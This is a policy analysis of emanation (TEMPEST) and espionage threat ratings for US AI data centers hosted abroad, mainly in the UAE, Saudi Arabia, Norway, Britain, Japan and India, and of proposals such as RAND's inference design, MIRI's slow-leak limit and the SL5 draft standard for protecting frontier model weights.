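If the host government is the spy, a state technician can install the receiver during a repair, and the police will have orders to leave it alone. The UAE would rate medium if the threat of losing its chips would normally restrain it, or high if it learned from Project Raven that the penalties are mild. Saudi Arabia could be medium or high as well, or low if its services really lack the skill. A hostile host would also have easier methods than radio interception, such as bribing an employee or ordering a carrier to copy traffic, so its technical threat rating could be worse than its TEMPEST grade.

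An engineer working for China or Iran could install the receiver without the host government's knowledge. China has the skill and the motive, and its relations with Washington are already poor. Iran has shown that it is willing to attack data centers, though there is no public evidence that it can read their emissions. In this scenario, the UAE and Saudi Arabia would both be rated high, unless the rating covers only the host's own intelligence services.

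**The host is an active protector.** Emirati or Saudi officers search the plant rooms with Americans, find the receiver and arrest the engineer. A foreign intelligence service would have to expect losses of people and equipment, which would support a low or medium grade. A rented hall in central Riyadh would be harder to protect than a fenced desert campus, because its neighbors might include embassies and foreign companies that the police cannot easily search.

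| Assumption | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Host is the spy | Medium or high | Low, medium or high |
| Host is an unwilling venue, and third countries count | High | High |
| Host is an active protector | Low or medium | Low or medium |

The three roles can overlap. On the same campus, a government could hunt Iranian agents, tolerate Chinese contractors and spy on its own dissidents' chatbot conversations.

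### The ratings that the evidence allows

The public evidence is consistent with any TEMPEST threat environment from low to high for both the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but low is the hardest to defend. It requires that the host not spy, whether from friendship, fear or lack of skill, and that either third countries do not count or the host keeps them away. A high rating requires only one capable intelligence service with little to lose by spying.

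The case for a low rating is somewhat better for the UAE because the July rule is strong evidence of a close relationship. Saudi Arabia's case depends more on the limited public record of its technical abilities, so one new disclosure could change it quickly.

The evidence is consistent with a technical threat rating of medium, high or critical in both countries. Low would be difficult to justify because the rating covers all kinds of technical spying and seems to count foreign intelligence services. Critical would require a much harsher view of the host, or of China's freedom to operate there, than recent U.S. arms and chip approvals suggest, but those approvals are political decisions and do not rule it out. The line between medium and high matters most to a builder because it separates Category III from the stricter categories.

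Several facts would narrow these ranges:

- **How the definitions treat third countries.** If only the host's own services count, the main argument for a high TEMPEST grade disappears in both countries.
- **G42's status after April 6, 2027.** American ownership would support a lower grade only if it also gave Americans control of the land, guards and plant rooms. An extension without those changes would add little.
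- **The unpublished security terms for Stargate UAE and Humain.** A right to search nearby buildings at short notice and remove devices would be evidence that the host was acting as a protector.
- **The Chinese equipment and contractors near each site.** A complete inventory would show how many opportunities a Chinese service has, though not whether it uses them.
- **A confirmed case of emanation interception.** If the host were responsible, low would be very hard to defend. If the host had caught a foreign team and shared the evidence with Washington, the case for a lower grade would be stronger than it is now.

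## Can a site abroad be rated low threat?

The public evidence makes a low rating hard to defend for Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. One could go further and argue that no foreign site deserves one if it holds frontier weights, the weights of the most capable AI models:

1. A low rating depends on the host state's goodwill, because a state able to host a large campus could probably also intercept its signals.
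2. Frontier weights are valuable enough to tempt even a friendly intelligence service.
3. Only the host state can authorize a search outside the fence.
4. Therefore no foreign site is low threat for frontier weights.

This is wrong as a claim about the official grades, which describe places and not the data kept there. It is a better argument for protecting frontier weights wherever they are, including in the United States.

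### Goodwill and capability

A country rich enough to power a gigawatt campus can afford good receivers and people to run them, so a low rating must rest largely on Washington's trust that the country won't use them against the site. The 1995 threat list apparently named several US partners because they were able to intercept emanations.

Judging a threat normally means considering intent as well as capability. British submarines carry missiles that could destroy American cities, but the United States does not plan its defenses around a British attack. NSTISSC also recognized low-threat countries as a category in its 1993 rules, which set separate review requirements for them.

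One of them covers facilities within 200 meters of what is probably a threatening country's embassy, which would make sense only if such countries could have embassies in low-threat places. So the presence of Chinese or Russian officers alone probably does not rule out a low rating, in Oslo or in Abu Dhabi, though their freedom to work close to American facilities still might.

### Would a friendly service steal model weights?

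Friendly governments spy on each other, and at least one has reportedly done it through compromising emanations. In his 1987 memoir *Spycatcher*, Peter Wright, a former officer of the British security service MI5, described how the British read French diplomatic messages in London from 1960 to 1963. The French embassy's cipher machine left a faint trace of the uncoded text on the cable that carried the coded version. France was an ally, but Britain was negotiating to join the European Economic Community and wanted to know what the French were thinking.

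Foreign governments spy on companies too. Pierre Marion, who ran France's foreign intelligence service in the early 1980s, later acknowledged that it had spied on American technology firms. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, warned in *Security* that other countries with skilled hackers would still have reasons to attack American AI labs even if China caught up.

But an intelligence service that wanted a whole model would get it much faster by hacking the network or recruiting a technician than by collecting stray signals, and a TEMPEST grade does not measure the risk of hacking or recruitment.

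US reviewers also consider the value of the data separately from the threat at the location. STIG Viewer's *ECTC 1*, a Defense Department security control, lists the two as different factors, as does NSTISSC's instruction. The separation is not complete, because NSTISSC adds that sensitivity is "useful in determining the likelihood that an adversary may target the facility". Valuable data therefore raise both the cost of a theft and the chance that someone will attempt it:

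expected yearly loss = chance of an attempt × chance of success × cost of the theft

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a friendly host has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of trying to intercept signals from an ordinary American office, where a theft would cost $10 million. For a data hall holding frontier model weights, the chance is 1 in 100 and the cost is $10 billion. If a tenth of attempts succeed, the expected yearly loss is $1,000 for the office and $10 million for the hall. The hall's expected loss is 10,000 times the office's, but the host's greater temptation accounts for only a factor of 10. The other factor of 1,000 comes from the higher cost of a theft, so the premise about temptation can mislead.

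Raising a whole country's threat rating over one data hall would be clumsy, because it would also affect every other American facility there. A CTTA could instead recommend strong protection for the hall and leave the country's rating alone. Top secret data would be reviewed even in a low-threat country, but frontier model weights are not because nobody has classified them, so giving Norway or Britain a higher threat rating would not get the weights reviewed.

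### Searches and foreign spies in the United States

Only the host state can authorize a search of its territory, though it can agree to one in advance. This affects the inspectable space around a building more than the country's threat rating, and enough distance can make a search unnecessary. An AI company in Virginia also has no right to search the building next door and has to persuade the police to do it. Its advantage over a company abroad is that these police don't work for a foreign government, but they still need a warrant or the owner's consent.

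Foreign intelligence services operate in the United States as well. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) gives an example from Wyoming, where in 2024 the US government closed a data site with Chinese owners because it was close to a nuclear missile base and could have been used for surveillance. Much of NSTISSC's rule for domestic facilities is illegible, but top secret data seem to trigger a review at those facilities, as they do in a low-threat country. If valuable data and nearby spies were enough to rule out a low rating, much of the United States would not qualify for one either.

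Domestic sites still have advantages. Shah and Feldman argue that tampering is much easier overseas, and that at home the government can block foreign ownership of a data center or ban an adversary's equipment. It does not always use those powers. In early 2026, the administration shelved a draft Commerce Department rule restricting Chinese equipment in American data centers. The SCIF rules also treat construction abroad as riskier. *ICS 705-1*, the physical security standard for SCIFs, requires specially trained technicians to watch construction only when the site is outside the United States and the builders do not use cleared contractors.

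### How fast goodwill can change

Iran was a close American partner in 1978. By the end of 1979 the United States had lost two listening posts there that monitored Soviet missile tests, and Iranian militants were holding American diplomats hostage. In July 2005 Uzbekistan gave US forces 180 days to leave an air base they had used since 2001. Abu Dhabi's first 200 megawatts took about 19 months to build, so a company given similar notice could not build a replacement before it had to leave.

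An operator can move the weights much faster, erasing the keys in seconds and sending a copy of the model to another country in minutes. An open break with the host would therefore threaten the company's computing capacity more than its secrets, if the staff acted before anyone seized the building. Brookings researchers also worry that if moving is expensive, the host can use the data centers as leverage in a diplomatic dispute.

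A secret change in a government's intentions is a greater emanation risk than an open one. A government could remain friendly in public and keep buying American chips, but decide to put a receiver in a plant room. A yearly rating would reflect that decision only if US intelligence had detected it. Since a building may last for decades, its designers should plan for a worse threat rating than the country has when the building opens.

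### Norway and the United Kingdom

Norway is probably the best candidate for a low rating among countries with a large AI project. Nscale is building a data center at Kvandal, near Narvik, with backing from the Norwegian industrial group Aker, and OpenAI is a customer. The contractor, Hent, has signed a contract to build three buildings with a total capacity of 100 megawatts and expects to finish in 2027 (Fenstad, 2026, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*).

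Norway is a NATO ally that depends on the United States for much of its defense, and it has no public record of stealing from American technology companies. Its intelligence service is skilled, and one uncertain reading of the 1995 list includes Norway. A low threat rating would still be reasonable under the rule reconstructed from the 1993 fragments, because a capable service with little motive and much to lose is unlikely to take the risk.

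A low threat rating would not make the site's utilities safe. Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV* reported that Nscale had formed a joint venture with Nordkraft, a regional energy group, to manage the facilities. An American tenant in Riyadh would be nervous about a similar arrangement with the local power company. In Norway, Nordkraft itself is less of a worry than someone breaking into its systems. In August 2025 the head of Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers for taking control of a dam that April and releasing water for hours.

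In September 2025 Nscale and Microsoft announced a 50-megawatt AI data center in Loughton, just outside London. Britain is clearly capable of exploiting stray signals from such a site. Its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, is among the best in the world, and judging by Wright's account, British services could already exploit such signals more than 60 years ago. A site in Britain could therefore be rated low threat only on the basis of British goodwill.

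That goodwill is unusually deep. According to *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, American SCIF rules have a chapter on placing officers from "Second Parties", the closest intelligence partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), inside US facilities. If the United States lets British officers work inside its own secure rooms, it can reasonably give London a low TEMPEST threat rating. Britain and Norway also share NATO's emanation standards for equipment with the United States. These standards have three levels of protection, according to IEEE's *Tempest / Data Security*. American and local inspectors could therefore work from a common set of tests.

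Close partners can still use their laws against American companies. In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted cloud backups. Apple then withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers. For a tenant in Loughton, a legal order to weaken its encryption might be a greater threat than a hidden receiver, and a low TEMPEST grade would not reflect the risk of such an order.

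### Japan and India

Japan is a treaty ally with an advanced electronics industry, and it appears clearly on the 1995 list. In March 2025 SoftBank, OpenAI's partner in Stargate UAE, bought part of a former Sharp display factory in Sakai, near Osaka, to convert into an AI data center of about 150 megawatts. The Japanese government would risk its main security guarantee by spying on an American tenant, so the evidence would support a low or medium grade.

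The greater concern in Japan is whether the host could keep others from spying on the site. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that the NSA had found Chinese military hackers deep inside Japan's classified defense networks in 2020. The breach shows that a loyal host can have weak security, though not that China could place a receiver in Sakai. An American tenant there would depend on Japanese authorities to find a device in the surrounding factories.

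India is closer to the Gulf cases. In October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, with gigawatt-scale data centers. India works with the United States on defense but is not an ally, and Indian law lets the government order companies to decrypt data. In August 2025 Washington raised tariffs on most Indian goods to 50 percent, which shows how quickly relations can worsen.

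Fear of discovery may not restrain India much either. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Indian intelligence officer with directing a failed plot to kill an American citizen in New York. India has denied that such killings are its policy. If the charge is true, at least one Indian official took a far greater diplomatic risk than hiding a receiver would involve. Medium seems the most likely TEMPEST grade for a site in India, and high is possible. The conclusion that a foreign site cannot be low threat may well be right for India, but the reasons are specific to India and do not apply to Norway.

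### A hall on a US base in the Gulf

No publicly known project would put a commercial AI hall on an American base in the Gulf. If the Pentagon built a small AI hall for its own use at Al Udeid in Qatar or Al Dhafra in the UAE, US forces could search the surrounding ground without asking the host country each time, provided the base agreement allowed it.

The hall's rating would not necessarily improve, because the SCIF rules use the rating of the nearest listed city. A hall at Al Dhafra could therefore have the same technical threat rating as a rented hall in Abu Dhabi while being much less exposed. The rating reflects how hard someone might try to spy on the hall, but how easily they would succeed depends on the site. A hall in a low-threat country could still be exposed if it shared a thin wall with an unknown tenant.

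A data center on a base might still rely on the host country for electricity and water. The host could also end the basing agreement, as Uzbekistan did. And a base is a military target. Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid in June 2025, before the war that damaged Amazon's data centers.

### Containing the signals at any site

If a building lets very little signal out, getting a low rating is less important, and whether the host country is friendly could matter much less. According to MIRI's survey, some existing metal enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion, over a wide range of frequencies. In open air, a signal loses that much power when the distance increases 100,000-fold, so a receiver 10 meters from such an enclosure would pick up about as much as it would from an unshielded server 1,000 kilometers away.

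The figure comes from tests of enclosures. MIRI points out that an AI rack needs large openings for air, power and fiber, which make that level of protection hard to reach. There are two main proposals for dealing with the emanations that still escape.

**RAND's secure inference data center** reduces the number of ways information can get out. RAND describes a purpose-built SL5 facility that runs finished models and does not train them. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that critical components behave as specified. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) sets similar restrictions for an AI data center facing a hostile state: fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight control over what comes in.

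Such a site would suit a foreign location. It would have fewer repairs and visitors, so the host would have fewer chances to send in a technician. Its fixed software would make it harder to install malware that turns power use into a signal. A carrier would learn little because the site would have no ordinary network connection.

The same restrictions would make it useless for a popular chatbot. Comer and Young's design works intermittently and tolerates delays, while a chatbot's users expect an answer within seconds. RAND recommends its own design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says builders could start now with proven technology. A data diode doesn't stop signals from leaking along a power cable, so the building would still need shielding and filters. It also wouldn't stop the host country's soldiers from walking in, although the operator could erase the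 keys first.

**MIRI's slow-leak proposal** is to limit data leaks to a few kilobits per second rather than prevent them entirely. It relies on the weights being very large, which IAPS also considers a major advantage for defenders because nobody can memorize a terabyte or easily smuggle it out.

Ordinary walls would not be enough. MIRI cites an experiment in which software made a computer's memory chips transmit 100,000 bits per second through 15 centimeters of concrete. At that rate a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 65 days to leak, compared with three and a half years at the proposed limit.

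Small secrets are the proposal's main weakness. RAND warns that algorithmic insights, the ideas that make training more efficient, "can leak through low-bandwidth channels". Thiergart noted that such a secret can be just a couple of lines of code. An operator could keep research code and master keys out of the hall, but not the temporary keys or the users' conversations.

The proposal also comes from a three-week study of treaty verification, which is a different problem from theft. MIRI assumes a "covert adversary", a facility owner who will cheat only if the risk of being caught is low. This assumption fits the UAE or Saudi Arabia fairly well, since either could lose its chip supply if caught, but not a Chinese or Iranian intelligence service, which would lose only one agent and a receiver.

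Inspections are less effective against a thief, too. If a fraction *p* of the racks contain hidden devices and inspectors take apart *n* racks at random, their chance of finding at least one device is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A treaty violator who needs a secret cluster might have to tamper with a tenth of the racks, and inspecting ten racks would reveal the cheating about 65 percent of the time. A thief might need only a single device among a thousand racks. The same inspection would find it about 1 percent of the time, even though inspectors would have dismantled $40 million worth of equipment. MIRI wants members of any future treaty to build a prototype and attack it before relying on the design, and an AI company would be wise to do the same.

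### What the SL5 drafters require

The most developed proposal for containment is the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It is designed to counter attackers with the resources of about 1,000 experts, budgets of up to $1 billion and years to work. A friendly country's intelligence service could fit that description as easily as a hostile one's.

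The chapter on facilities requires emanation protection in every "Red Zone", an area that stores or processes protected information or has a network connection to it. Builders must install radio shielding and condition the power supply so that nobody outside can analyze the load. Wireless devices are banned, so equipment must use cables. Systems that handle the most sensitive models also need shielded racks inside the shielded area. The chapter makes no exception for friendly countries, so Red Zones in Narvik and Abu Dhabi would both need protection.

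The drafters do not confine the network to the United States in their architecture or facility rules. They allow it to include several distant sites, all of which must meet the full standard. But several of their requirements would make a foreign site awkward:

- **Weights:** Each "weight enclave", the isolated area where systems can use the weights directly, has to be in a single facility. Large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted drives, which a courier would have to take through the host state's customs.
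- **Cables:** All enclave traffic that leaves the Red Zone needs physically protected cables, even if it is encrypted. That would be hard to arrange where a state carrier owns the ducts.
- **Staff:** Anyone without the highest level of vetting needs an escort in a Red Zone. The drafters have not decided how to screen non-US citizens and staff in international offices to an equivalent standard.
- **Connections:** The network has no link to the internet. A campus that sells AI to the public could not be part of it.

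The ban on outside connections matters most for the Gulf. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard mainly for AI labs that are close to automating their own research, and it would not cover most commercial work in Abu Dhabi. In 2025 Thiergart was still asking whether a lab could run models for users at all under SL5. RAND's inference design suggests that a lab could, but only for customers who accept tight restrictions.

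The drafters have not decided what TEMPEST classification Red Zones should have, how much the racks must weaken signals, or how to isolate the power and cooling that several zones share. They would also let a company's own chief security officer certify a site, but they ask whether that would give enough assurance. An officer under pressure to open a $6 billion phase abroad would have a strong incentive to assume that the host country was friendly.

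The work is attracting official interest. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026) included a talk by Thiergart on SL5 and one by RAND's Jair Aguirre on a standard for SL3, a lower level. SL3 may be a more realistic target for a commercial campus, but RAND does not intend it to stop the most capable states.

### Sorting the work by location

Brookings asks "which assets and workloads can be located in which jurisdictions and under what conditions". This is a more useful question than whether a country is low threat, because a company can move a workload much more easily than Washington can change a rating. Brookings plans to publish a framework for answering it by about May 2027. In the meantime, the public evidence supports a rough division like this one:

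| Workload | Main secrets | Reasonable location |
|---|---|---|
| Running models whose weights are public | Users' conversations | Commercial hall in the Gulf, with filtered power lines |
| Running a company's older models | Conversations, keys, weights of declining value | The same, with master keys in a shielded enclave |
| Running its newest model | Conversations, keys, frontier weights | Shielded halls, preferably at home or in a close ally |
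| Training and research on unreleased models | Frontier weights, training methods, research notes | United States |

Brookings points out that training depends little on location, while answering users' requests works better near the users. But being nearby sometimes helps only a little. Light takes about 0.11 seconds to travel through fiber from Abu Dhabi to Virginia and back, which could annoy someone talking to a voice assistant but hardly matters for an AI agent that spends an hour on a programming task. A company could therefore serve some Gulf customers from the United States, unless they insisted on keeping their data in their own country.

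Sorting workloads by risk is hard to enforce over time. The same chips can often both train and run models, and an operator with idle capacity in Abu Dhabi would be tempted to use it for research. Brookings puts running models for research in the same high-risk group as training, but from outside the data hall it could look much like ordinary customer use. Gulf customers who have paid for a gigawatt of capacity will also want the newest model. If OpenAI offered them only older models, a competitor might offer them its newest.

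Colocation, in which several companies rent space in the same building, creates another difficulty. Shah and Feldman report that it accounts for more than 90 percent of public data centers and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. In these sites, the choice of building can matter more than the choice of country. Landlords rarely reveal their other tenants, so a company that chooses a friendly country for its newest model might still end up one rack away from a Chinese competitor.

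### Keeping frontier training in the United States

The case for training in the United States is strongest for research. Training sites hold secrets small enough for a slow leak to expose, and American police and counterintelligence officers can investigate the people living and working near a domestic site. Users don't benefit from being near a training run, so a company that moves it home loses little beyond any cheap power and investment the host state offered.

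Those can be hard to replace. Brookings notes that a grid connection can take years in some parts of the United States, and that several states are considering moratoriums on new data centers. But the country still has one of the fastest times to power in the world. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* found strong potential in several regions, though every site had drawbacks.

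Federal land could help with power and distance. In 2025 the Energy Department asked for ideas about building on its sites, and RAND responded with *Locating AI Data Centers on DOE Land* (2025). That July the department chose four sites for AI data centers, including Idaho National Laboratory. The laboratory covers about 890 square miles, almost 90 times the planned area of the Abu Dhabi campus, and already has its own guards.

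Staffing a site is harder than finding land for it. Thiergart doubts that top engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data center. AI companies also employ many people who are not US citizens, and Thiergart thinks the government's clearance process is too slow for the industry. If the engineers work in San Francisco and the chips are in Idaho, research secrets will be in both places, and the office may be the easier target.

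Training at home also protects a model only until the company deploys it abroad. Once OpenAI copies new weights to Abu Dhabi to serve customers there, the weights are as exposed as if they had been trained on the campus. The company can still keep its training methods and research notes at home. Waiting several months before deploying abroad would also make stolen weights less valuable, but a company that releases its best model everywhere on the same day loses that benefit.
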